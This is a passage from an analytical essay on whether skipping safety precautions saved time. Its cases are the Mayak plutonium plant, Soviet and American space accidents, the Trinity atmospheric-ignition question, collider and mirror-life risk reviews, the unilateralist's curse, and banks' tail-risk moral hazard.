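Neither author says how much time was saved, but Medvedev's data on uranium allow a rough estimate. Replacing 39,000 blocks would have taken about 65 tonnes of uranium metal, and Soviet mines yielded enough for about 50 tonnes in 1948. If mines in Germany and Czechoslovakia supplied enough for another 50 tonnes, the plant would have had the new blocks in about eight months. The repair took two months, so the dangerous method saved about six. It would have saved about three months if imports were twice as large, and about 13 if there were none.

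At its usual rate of 0.1 kg a day, the reactor produced about 18 kg of plutonium in six months, enough for roughly three bombs. But it's not clear that the first test came any sooner. The first plutonium left the separation plant in February, while the reactor was still shut down, and the first plutonium metal was made on 16 April, only three weeks after the restart. Irradiated fuel had to cool for 30 to 40 days before separation, so that metal must have come from fuel that workers had removed before the restart.

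Diakov estimates that the reactor made 16.5 kg of plutonium in 1948, and the first bomb needed about 6 kg. If that estimate is right and the new separation plant could recover even half of the plutonium, the safe method might have produced the first bomb just as soon. The managers could not be sure of this because nobody could calculate exactly how much plutonium the fuel contained. Beria was asking every day when there would be more plutonium, and Brokhovich describes Kurchatov as working with a noose around his neck. The managers themselves would have been punished immediately for a delay, while most of the harm from radiation would come later and to other people.

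### Workers, river and explosion

The separation plant was a more dangerous place to work than the reactor. About 600 plant workers whom doctors monitored received an average of 1.4 Sv in 1950 and 1.9 Sv in 1951, according to Bochkareva. Some managers had left washrooms and decontamination facilities out of the designs, citing pressure from above, and people ate in a canteen inside one of the production buildings. Doctors diagnosed radiation illness in more than 2,000 of the plant's workers between 1948 and 1958.

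Averages for the whole workforce are lower because they include safer jobs and later years. *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers* reports a mean gamma dose of 0.3 Sv in 1951 and career doses above 1 Sv for 17% of workers. *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system* follows 22,377 workers, whose mean total dose was 0.43 gray (about 0.43 Sv for gamma rays). Of these workers, 43 had acute radiation sickness. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* reports that Mayak's workers received substantially more external radiation on average than Hanford's.

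Such doses eventually slowed production. By 1952, Brokhovich writes, doctors had temporarily taken 75% of the separation plant's process and repair staff off the job, even though the plant employed twice the normal number. People at the plant warned in letters that nobody could work in such conditions, and officials discussed closing it.

The separation process also left far more liquid waste than the designers had planned for, and the steel tanks could not hold it all, so the plant poured much of it into the nearby lake and the Techa River. *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure* puts the total at 76 million cubic metres, containing 2.75 million curies of radioactivity, about 95% of which entered the river between March 1950 and November 1951. In 1950, 41 villages lay downstream. Many villagers drank the water because secrecy kept officials from telling them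 what was in it. Medvedev cites official reports that the pollution affected about 124,000 people, of whom 28,000 received high doses, and that doctors recorded 935 cases of radiation sickness. The authorities resettled about 8,000 people, but not until 1955.

Storing waste in tanks was also dangerous. On 29 September 1957, a tank exploded after a cooling system failed, throwing off its 160-tonne concrete lid. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, estimates that the explosion released 20 million curies, of which about 90% settled near the site and 2 million spread over hundreds of kilometres. The authorities moved between 10,000 and 12,000 people. They published nothing official about the accident until 1989 (Vasilenko, 2019). Brokhovich attributes the explosion partly to poor maintenance after many experienced workers had left.

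### Hanford's own releases

Hanford's managers also accepted harm to other people. The plant released roughly 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine-131 into the air, most of it by the end of 1947, because it separated fuel after short cooling times and at first had no filters to catch the iodine. The cooling water that its reactors returned to the Columbia River carried radioactive sodium, phosphorus, zinc and arsenic.

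The best-known release, the Green Run, was deliberate. After the Soviet test in August 1949, American officials wanted a way to monitor Soviet plutonium production from the air, according to the National Park Service's *The Green Run*. On 2 and 3 December, Hanford's operators dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, instead of the usual 90 to 100, without using the scrubbers that normally removed about 90% of the iodine. ACHRE, a government committee on human radiation experiments, estimated that about 8,000 curies of iodine were released, and a later reanalysis raised the estimate to about 11,000. The total release, including other substances, was almost 28,000 curies, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The Green Run did not speed up plutonium production, so it is evidence that officials were willing to expose the public, but not of what they could gain by doing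 so.

Comparing the two sites by curies alone would be misleading, because the isotopes decay at very different rates. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, though it can damage the thyroid before it decays, while the strontium-90 and caesium-137 in the Techa take about 30 years to lose half of theirs. Worker doses are a better guide to how the two plants treated people, and they were much higher at Mayak.

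### Separating corner-cutting from other causes of speed

Several other things sped up the Soviet programme, and at least two probably did more to bring forward the first test than skipping radiation protection did.

Spies gave Soviet scientists detailed information about the American plutonium bomb, and the leaders of the Soviet project decided to copy it. Scholars of the project often suggest that this saved a year or two. The intelligence helped less with the reactor, because Soviet designers used vertical fuel channels instead of horizontal ones like Hanford's, and had to learn about corrosion for themselves.

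Foreign uranium probably saved the Soviet project more than a year. By Medvedev's figures, Soviet mines would not have produced enough for the reactor's first load until late 1949. Most of that load came from stocks captured in Germany and from German and Czechoslovak mines.

The time saved by forced labour is harder to estimate in months. At the end of 1944 the whole Soviet uranium industry employed only about 500 people, because volunteers would not go to remote mines in Central Asia. After the security police took over and brought in prisoners and deportees, ore processing rose from about 10,000 tonnes in 1945 to 176,000 in 1947. At Mayak, prisoners and soldiers made up most of a construction force that reached 45,000 in 1948. Hanford's construction force also peaked at about 45,000, but its workers were hired. Coercion may therefore have helped the Soviet state about as much as high wages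 helped the American one. Forced labour was itself a serious harm, though of a different kind from skipping radiation protection.

The project also had priority for the country's money and materials, which Stalin guaranteed by signing even minor decisions. The reactor still started seven months after the date he had set.

By comparison, the gain from accepting radiation harm looks modest, at most about eight months out of 45. There was no reactor for the first 31 months, so exposing workers to more radiation could not have saved time then. Under the middle estimate of uranium supply, the dangerous repair later brought the first test forward by zero to about six months. Cooling the fuel for 30 to 40 days, compared with 90 to 100 at Hanford in 1949, saved perhaps two more months.

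Some of this gain only made up for delays that haste had caused. Nikolai Burdakov, who worked on the reactors, wrote that the schedule left almost no time to finish research before the reactors started. The tubes corroded partly because nobody had tested aluminium for long under such conditions, and the replacements had a protective coating that the first set lacked. But building first and testing later may have let the reactor start many months sooner, and the estimate leaves out that saving.

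The gain was probably larger for the bombs that followed. The repair made about three more bombs possible, and the plant could keep running because it dumped waste in the Techa when it had nowhere else to put it. These figures are guesses, because they depend on comparing Mayak with a hypothetical programme that had the same spies, prisoners and uranium but better protection. The comparison with Hanford also cannot show how much faster the Americans would have been if they had accepted Mayak's doses.

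The later history of Mayak suggests that most of the harm was avoidable once engineers understood the process. In 1953 and 1954, doses fell to less than half their earlier level, and by 1960 most were within the limits. Meanwhile, the first reactor's output rose from 19 kg of plutonium in 1949 to about 58 kg a year in the early 1950s and about 152 kg a year by the end of the decade. Bochkareva writes that newer Soviet plants avoided overexposing their staff, partly by learning from Mayak.

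## The race to the Moon

Radiation at Mayak injured thousands of people but rarely stopped production for long. Haste usually disrupts a rocket programme much sooner, because a failed shortcut can destroy the vehicle, kill people and halt flights while engineers look for the cause. The dates of the failures and the flights that followed provide a way to estimate whether skipping a precaution saved time overall.

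The United States and the Soviet Union each bore almost all the risk of their own programs. An accident killed a country's own crews and workers, delayed its flights and gave its rival time to catch up.

### A missile for the anniversary

The R-16 was a Soviet intercontinental missile, not a Moon rocket, but its development shows how Soviet managers handled deadlines. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* reports that work was ahead of schedule for a July 1961 launch when Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, commander of the missile forces, demanded a launch by 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the revolution.

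On 23 October, with the missile fuelled on the pad, a faulty control panel burst the wrong membranes in its fuel lines. The missile could then stay fuelled for only two days, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*. There was no procedure for draining it, and its corrosive propellants would have left it unusable for another attempt. Workers suggested draining it anyway, but Nedelin refused, according to NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age*.

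Technicians continued the repairs, and the next day about 250 people were near the missile. Nedelin was sitting less than 20 metres from it. The onboard batteries were already live when someone reset a switch, which ignited the second-stage engine directly above the full tanks of the first stage. The explosion killed 92 people, including Nedelin.

The investigators hoped to resume tests in November, but the next R-16 did not fly until 2 February 1961, just over three months after the explosion. Since they expected to have another missile ready within weeks, even with a burnt pad to repair, draining the first one would probably have delayed the launch by only weeks, so refusing to drain it lost time. It is less clear whether the rushed schedule as a whole lost time, because the February flight still came five months before the original date.

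### Three men without pressure suits

Voskhod 1 is the best example of a shortcut that worked. On 12 October 1964, the Soviet Union launched the first crew of three, five months before the American Gemini programme first flew two men. Engineers had fitted the crew into a cabin designed for one by leaving out the ejection seat and the pressure suits. Without suits, all three men would have died if the cabin had leaked. In March 1965, a cosmonaut made the first spacewalk from Voskhod 2, although the Soviets had not completed a successful uncrewed test of the mission.

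These flights won headlines but did little to prepare for a Moon landing, which required two spacecraft to meet and dock. The United States did not copy the shortcut. It flew ten crewed Gemini missions in 1965 and 1966 and achieved the first docking in March 1966, during a two-year gap in Soviet crewed flights.

The Soviets went on flying without suits in the next spacecraft, Soyuz. In June 1971, a valve opened during the return of Soyuz 11, the cabin lost its air, and three men died. The next crew flew 27 months later, wearing suits.

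### Soyuz 1 and Apollo 1

By early 1967, Soviet engineers had tried to fly Soyuz three times without a crew. The first spacecraft used up its steering fuel within 15 minutes and eventually blew itself up. The second launch was aborted on the ground, but the escape rocket then fired and started a fire that destroyed the pad and killed one man. The third spacecraft came back with a hole in its base that would have killed a crew. *Challenge to Apollo*, a history published by NASA, reports that most of the designers still recommended a crewed flight (Siddiqi, 2000). The plan was for two spacecraft to dock and two cosmonauts to cross from one to the other.

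Vladimir Komarov took off alone in Soyuz 1 on 23 April 1967. A solar panel failed to open, so managers cancelled the launch of a second spacecraft and brought him back early. His main parachute jammed in its container, the reserve tangled with the small parachute above it, and he died on impact on 24 April. The official inquiry blamed pressure and friction inside the container. Siddiqi thinks it more likely that technicians had left the containers uncovered during a heat treatment, which gave them a rough coating inside. The second spacecraft had undergone the same treatment, so its crew would probably have died too if it had flown.

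The three uncrewed attempts and Soyuz 1 had come two to 11 weeks apart, so another uncrewed flight might have delayed the program by about two months. If the coating was to blame, that flight would probably have revealed the problem. Instead, no cosmonaut flew for 18 months after Soyuz 1, and the docking mission took place in January 1969, 21 months late.

The Americans went even longer between crewed flights. On 27 January 1967, a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, which made the life-support system simpler and lighter but also let a fire spread very fast. It had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel. The first Apollo crew flew in Apollo 7 on 11 October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire. But NASA kept working on its Moon rocket during the pause,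 so the fire probably delayed the landing by much less than that.

Six weeks before Soyuz 1, General Nikolai Kamanin, who oversaw the cosmonauts, implied in a radio interview that haste had killed the Apollo crew and that the Soviet programme was free of it.

### The N1 and the Saturn V

The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, had 30 engines in its first stage. Engineers tested engines individually, but they never fired the whole stage on the ground. *Rockets and People* (Chertok, 2011) describes a conversation about this in December 1964 between the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, and one of his deputies, Boris Chertok. A test stand for the whole stage would have cost about a hundred million roubles and taken at least three to four years to build. Korolev understood its value but thought asking for it would endanger the project. "You all want to be squeaky clean," he told Chertok. Leonid Voskresensky,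 the deputy in charge of testing, opposed the decision so strongly that he threatened to stop working on the N1.

Chertok's team knew so many engines would be a problem. Even in missiles already in service, engine systems caused at least two failures per hundred launches. If each of the 42 engines in the N1's first three stages had failed on 2% of flights, each launch would have had a 57% chance of at least one engine failure (1 − 0.98^42). The team therefore built a system to detect a failing engine and shut it down before it exploded.

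All four launches failed while the first stage was still firing.

| Launch | What went wrong | Would firing the whole stage on the ground have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 1969 | The shutdown system wrongly stopped two engines, then stopped the rest at 70 seconds after a fire | Probably |
| 3 July 1969 | An engine exploded just after lift-off, and the rocket fell back and wrecked the pad | Possibly |
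| 27 June 1971 | The rocket rolled out of control and broke up within a minute | Probably not, since a stand would have held it still |
| 23 November 1972 | The tail exploded at 107 seconds, shortly before the first stage had finished its work | Probably |

The answers in the last column are rough judgements, and engineers disagreed for years about the causes of the last failure.

Skipping the test stand saved money, but perhaps not much time. If work on it had begun at the end of 1964, it would have been ready between late 1967 and late 1968. Other delays held up the first launch until February 1969. Testing and repairs might have postponed that launch by about another year. Without the stand, the Soviets spent 45 months on launches without producing a working rocket, including a gap of nearly two years after an explosion destroyed the pad.

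The first stage of the American Saturn V had only five engines, each far more powerful. NASA built stands big enough to fire the complete stage and tested every first stage this way before launching it.

NASA also took a large risk to save time. Wernher von Braun's team, which developed the Saturn V, wanted to fly the first stage with dummy upper stages and add the real ones in later launches. In 1963, George Mueller, the head of crewed spaceflight, decided that the first launch would carry working upper stages and an Apollo spacecraft. The launch succeeded on 9 November 1967, and the decision saved several test launches. The Soviet N1 also had working upper stages on its first flight, so the main difference was how much each side had tested on the ground.

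On the second Saturn V flight, in April 1968, two second-stage engines stopped early and the third stage failed to restart. Vibration had broken a fuel line. The problem had not appeared in ground tests because frost on the line had damped the vibration. Engineers fixed the fault, and in December NASA sent three men around the Moon on the third Saturn V flight, Apollo 8.

According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the Soviets had planned to send cosmonauts around the Moon a few days before Apollo 8, but postponed the flight after an uncrewed test craft, Zond 6, failed to land safely. The Americans took the greater risk with a crew and won that part of the race, although they also had a much better rocket.

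### What the shortcuts gained

Judging these decisions by who did something first would make recklessness look better than it was. The Soviets achieved two firsts with Voskhod, but it could not dock with another spacecraft, whereas the Americans' Saturn V could take people to the Moon.

| Decision | What it gained | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing the fuelled R-16 | Nothing | A delay of about three months |
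| Flying Voskhod 1 without suits | The first crew of three | No accident on that flight, but three deaths in 1971 and a 27-month gap |
| Putting a crew on Soyuz 1 | Perhaps two months, if it had worked | 18 months without a crewed flight |
| Using pure oxygen in Apollo 1 | A simpler, lighter cabin | More than 20 months until a crew flew |
| Not firing the N1's whole first stage | The cost of a stand and perhaps a year | Four failures and no working rocket |
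| Launching the Saturn V with every stage working | Several fewer launches | A working rocket |

In at least three of these cases, the accidents seem to have caused longer delays than the time the shortcut could have saved. But these estimates describe what happened, not what the managers should have expected. A shortcut that saves two months and has a 5% chance of causing an 18-month delay is worth taking if only time matters, since the expected delay is about one month. Soyuz 1 was a bad bet even if only time mattered, because after three failed attempts the managers had good reason to think the chance of a long delay was far higher than 5%.

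### Other reasons the Soviets lost

Skipped tests probably did not decide who reached the Moon first. RussianSpaceWeb points out that even if both N1 launches in 1969 had succeeded, a Soviet landing would have been at least two years away, because the crew ship and lander were not ready. Siddiqi adds that none of the first four N1s could have lifted the 95 tonnes needed for even a basic landing mission.

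The Soviet Union's late start explains much of this. President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, and the first Saturn I, a smaller forerunner of the Saturn V, flew that October. According to Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon*, Korolev was still trying to win a firm commitment from Khrushchev in June 1963. The Soviet government did not decree a landing until August 1964.

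The Soviets also divided their effort. Korolev's bureau competed with Vladimir Chelomey's, and the government ran separate projects for flying around the Moon and landing on it. The Soviet Union had no equivalent of NASA to coordinate the work, and some suppliers didn't know they were supposed to deliver parts. Siddiqi's *Fighting Each Other* (2014) describes how participants kept blaming the quarrel between Korolev and Valentin Glushko, the leading engine designer. Glushko would not build the engines Korolev wanted, so the work went to a bureau that, according to Chertok, had no experience with liquid-fuelled rocket engines.

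Money also mattered, and its effects are hard to separate from those of recklessness, because Korolev gave up the test stand partly out of fear for the N1's funding. A richer Soviet programme might have tested more and still lost. The N1's record is therefore good evidence that skipping tests can delay a working rocket, but weak evidence that the Soviet Union lost the race because it skipped them.

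### Learning from failure

Accidents made both programmes more careful. Soviet engineers enlarged and polished the parachute container and flew Soyuz several times without a crew before risking another cosmonaut. NASA replaced flammable materials, redesigned the hatch and stopped using pure oxygen in the cabin on the launch pad. For the fifth N1, the engine bureau developed engines that could be test-fired before flight, but the government halted the programme in 1974 before they flew.

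This worked because failures were obvious, harmed the programme that caused them and left people able to try again. The managers at Mayak had much less reason to change after their dangerous repair, because most of the harm appeared later.

The space programs did not always learn enough, even from obvious failures. After the uncrewed Soyuz flights, many officials argued that a cosmonaut could have corrected most of the faults by hand. Secrecy also kept NASA from learning from a Soviet accident before Apollo 1. In 1961, a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died in a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber, but the Soviet Union hid this until 1986.

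If the first failure destroys everyone, nobody can redesign anything afterwards. Until then, a reckless competitor may see only successes, which are weak evidence about small risks. Ten trials will all succeed about 90% of the time if each has a 1% chance of disaster, and about 35% of the time if each has a 10% chance. A competitor who waits for a disaster before becoming careful would therefore often behave the same way at either level of risk.

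## The Trinity test and other experiments that risked everyone

The planners of an experiment that might destroy everyone have to judge the danger beforehand, mostly by calculation. The best-known case is Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, which the United States carried out in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Three years earlier, physicists had asked whether such an explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

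### The question raised at Berkeley

In July 1942, Robert Oppenheimer met a small group of theoretical physicists in Berkeley, California, to study how an atomic bomb might work. The bomb would get its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, but one of the group, Edward Teller, was more interested in fusion, the joining of light ones. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), Enrico Fermi had suggested to Teller in 1941 that a fission explosion could start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller now asked whether the heat of a fission explosion could also start fusion in the nitrogen of the air. If the reaction in each patch of air ignited the next, it would spread around the world.

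Oppenheimer took a train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday by a lake in Michigan, while Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, worked through the problem. In a 1991 interview published in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), Bethe called the idea "absolute nonsense" and recalled that Teller was quickly convinced, and that Oppenheimer was too when he returned from Michigan.

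Other evidence suggests the matter was less settled. In *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Wiescher and Langanke (2024) report that Compton and Oppenheimer concluded experiments were needed to rule out ignition, but nobody had measured the relevant reaction rates before the bomb went off. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan reprints, suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject by 1991 and played down the doubts of 1945. At the test, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite.

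### Why the air does not burn

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the physics in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). They issued it in August 1946, a year after Trinity, so it can't have been the basis for the decision to test, though the earlier calculations were probably similar.

A fire spreads only if the burning part heats its surroundings faster than it loses heat. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if enormous heat makes them collide fast enough. Fusion releases energy, which the fragments share with nearby particles, including electrons. Hot electrons give off X-rays whenever nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to much of this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating the air next to the fire.

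The three physicists calculated a "safety factor", the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy production. The fire dies out if the factor is above 1. Where they were unsure, they assumed the more dangerous possibility. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide hard enough to touch, and that each reaction releases the largest plausible amount of energy.

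Even so, the factor stayed above 1 at every temperature. By Wellerstein's reading, its lowest value was about 1.6, uncomfortably close to 1, but that was at roughly 100 billion degrees, and a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million. A fission bomb would have had to use up more than a thousand tonnes of material to bring a large enough ball of air, about 57 metres in radius, to the dangerous temperature. The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. In a fireball that large, the electrons would also lose extra energy by colliding with light, which would stop the reaction.

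The report nevertheless ends by mentioning a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way, and by calling for further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

Later work strengthened their conclusion. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked another group to redo the analysis from first principles, and it reached essentially the same answer. Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory then measured the reactions with a purpose-built accelerator and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. In the 1970s, scientists at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would take about 20 times as much deuterium as the oceans contain and a bomb of at least 20 million megatons, compared with about 50 megatons for the largest bomb ever tested.

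### Compton's three in a million

Many accounts say that Compton set a limit on the acceptable risk. The story comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck wrote that Compton would let the project proceed only if calculations put the chance of destroying the world below three in a million. Horgan, citing the same article, gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller.

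This is weak evidence for a formal limit. Buck wrote 17 years after the conversation and had no scientific training. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. LA-602 also doesn't contain a probability to compare with a limit. The safety factor of 1.6 describes a flow of energy and can't be converted into odds without further assumptions.

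Bethe, who thought Buck had misunderstood Compton, insisted that ignition was impossible, not a matter of probability. He had been slightly less certain soon after the war, when Time magazine quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Compton may have said something like what Buck reported, but there is little reason to think the project ever used a numerical threshold.

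Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than risk ending mankind. The cautious player in the button game likewise considers shared ruin worse than defeat. Compton could still support the bomb because he came to believe the risk was negligible.

### Who decided, and what checking cost

A handful of scientists on a secret project made the judgement, and nobody outside the project reviewed their calculations. The rest of the world would have shared the catastrophe but did not know the question had been raised. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the philosopher Toby Ord credits the scientists with taking the danger seriously but points out that they wanted the bomb to work, which made it easier to believe a reassuring answer. Ord suggests that even under wartime secrecy they could have asked a second team to study the problem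 independently and a "red team" to make the strongest case against testing.

There is no sign that checking delayed the test. By Bethe's account, the main question was settled during Oppenheimer's trip to Michigan, and building the bomb then took three years. A team that ignored Teller's question would therefore have gained almost nothing.

Stricter checking could have taken much longer. Oak Ridge's accelerator was not built until the early 1950s. A wartime crash programme would presumably have been faster, but waiting for measurements might still have delayed the project by months or years. The project avoided that delay by relying on theory.

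The danger also differed from the yearly risks in the 20-year example because it depended on a fixed fact about nitrogen. Any country's first test would have carried the same risk, and once one bomb had exploded safely, another of the same size added no further risk. Enemies therefore shared an interest in knowing whether the air would burn, and if the calculations had shown that it would, the Americans would have had good reason to tell the Germans.

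German physicists had a similar worry. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later wrote that Werner Heisenberg gave no final answer when asked whether a chain reaction could be kept under control. Hitler was not pleased by the idea of the earth becoming a glowing star, though he sometimes joked about it. Nautilus attributes the small scale of the German effort to the physicists' doubt that they could deliver a bomb in time to affect the war, rather than to this worry.

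### The chance that the calculation is wrong

If a calculation puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, the real risk may be much higher, because the calculation may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a standard formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

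A safety report estimates only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possible flaw then adds a risk of one in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), which brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk.

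The assumed chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The other assumption has much weaker support, since nobody knows how likely disaster is if a safety argument fails. If that chance were one in a million, the total would be only two in a billion. The formula shows that we can't accept a very small estimate as it stands, but we can't use the formula to work out how far to raise the estimate.

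Ord thinks we should demand less than a 1% chance of a major error for Trinity. He doubts that the physicists achieved this, because in 1954 their successors underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb by a factor of three. If the chance of a major error was 1%, and the chance of ignition given such an error was 1 in 1,000, the risk was 1 in 100,000, about three times Compton's supposed limit. The 1-in-1,000 figure may well be too high, because the bomb was so far from the temperature needed for ignition that an error would have mattered only if it was very large and in the dangerous direction.

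Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way for it to do so, and not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster, so the two risks cancel. A bomb or a collider is different because it creates extreme conditions, and someone has proposed a specific way for those conditions to cause disaster.

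Independent arguments reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A second team that copies the first team's assumptions provides much less protection.

### Particle colliders

Colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began operating at Brookhaven, New York, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Others feared that a collision might make empty space collapse into a different state.

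The main reassurance was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years, many at higher energies, and the Moon and stars are still there. One analysis used this kind of evidence to put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in its argument. Even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

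The reasoning had a gap, because Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year, but nobody knew that during those five years.

For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, the main fear was that it would create tiny black holes. Giddings and Mangano's 2008 safety analysis offered several lines of defence:

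- Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost immediately.
- Even if they did not, they could be dangerous in a collider yet harmless when made by cosmic rays only if they could shed their electric charge, which is unlikely if they can't evaporate.
- Even if they could, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

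A series of defences, each of which matters only if the previous one fails, is much stronger than a single long argument. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists published no odds of a black-hole disaster, but Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10^−40. That figure can only be the risk assuming the reasoning is right, because no human argument is anywhere near that reliable.

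Skipping these reviews would have saved very little time or money, because they were desk studies that physicists could do while others built the machines, at a tiny fraction of the machines' cost. Refusing to switch on the colliders would have been a real sacrifice for the reviewers' own field.

### Mirror life

Biologists have raised the alarm about mirror life much earlier, before anyone can create it. Many molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of the dangers and urged that nobody create mirror bacteria. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that the international scientific community has since taken up the issue.

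In 2025, the synthetic biologist John Glass told *Nature* that "pretty much everyone" thought creating mirror life was a very bad idea. Agreeing on this has been easier than finding a way to enforce it. In June 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reported that some scientists were pushing to ban or heavily restrict the research. The next month, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported that preventing mirror life was proving harder than one might think. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) described it as still hypothetical and perhaps 10 to 30 years away, and noted that policy discussions were only beginning.

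A laboratory that ignored the warning would get a head start towards a scientific first, though its other gains are less clear. Mirror-image molecules might lead to better medicines, but researchers can study them without making a living organism. Laboratories therefore give up little for now by stopping short of mirror life. They may give up more as permitted research gets closer to the forbidden step, and a state bioweapons programme might want the organism because it is dangerous.

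Biologists also can't answer the question as firmly as physicists answered Teller's, because the behaviour of a new organism in the wild is much harder to calculate than the energy balance of hot nitrogen. Releasing the organism to find out could cause the catastrophe.

### When the most optimistic person decides

Near-universal agreement not to run a dangerous experiment may not be enough to prevent it if any one laboratory can go ahead alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the "unilateralist's curse". When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, the one with the most favourable estimate of its value decides whether it happens. In the paper's model, these people all want what is best for everyone, and their estimates are right on average.

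Suppose an action would do harm, with a true value of −1, and each agent's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one agent makes this mistake is about 50% with four agents and 97% with 20. These figures assume independent errors. Laboratories that read the same warnings would probably make more similar judgements, so the chance would rise more slowly as their number grew.

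Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can discuss the evidence, follow a vote, or demand a higher expected benefit before acting. Ord describes how Fermi accepted such a vote in March 1939. Fermi wanted to publish work on the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, but Teller and Leo Szilard outvoted him. Szilard had also asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris not to publish, but the team published articles in March and April. A week after the second article, German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

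The reply *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This objection is reasonable for most discoveries, where a majority can be wrong and mistakes can be corrected, but it is weaker for an experiment that might kill everyone.

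## Banks that profited from rare disasters they would not pay for

Banks regularly take small chances of very large losses, known as *tail risks*. Enough banks have failed for economists to compare the reckless ones with the careful ones, whereas nobody could repeat the Trinity test to see how often such a gamble ends badly. A bank that takes a tail risk usually looks more profitable than its careful rivals until the loss occurs, and then other people often pay for much of it. Taking more risk because someone else will pay for the loss is called *moral hazard*.

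### How a losing bet can pay

Under limited liability, a bank's creditors bear its losses once the shareholders' own investment, called equity, is gone. Creditors would normally protect themselves by charging a risky bank higher interest or withdrawing their money. Deposit insurance prevents panics, but it weakens this check because depositors who know that a government fund will repay them have little reason to ask what the bank does with their money. Large creditors also stop asking if they expect a bailout.

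Suppose a bank with equity of 5 sells protection against a rare disaster. It earns 2 in a normal year but has a 4% chance each year of losing 50 instead.

| | Chance | Shareholders | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 96% | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Disaster | 4% | −5 | −45 | −50 |
| Yearly average | | +1.72 | −1.80 | −0.08 |

The business loses money on average, yet it earns its shareholders an average of 34% a year on their equity. If the bank pays out its profits, shareholders recover their investment after three normal years, and there is an 88% chance that the first three years are all normal. There is a 66% chance of a decade without a disaster, so most banks that made this bet would have ten years of excellent results.

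### The pressure on careful rivals

Managers may take such bets even when their investors would rather they didn't. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, explained why in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005), a warning to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He pointed out that investment managers' pay depends on how their returns compare with their competitors'. Investors are also quicker to put money into funds that do well than to leave funds that do badly, so managers gain more from a good year than they lose in a bad one.

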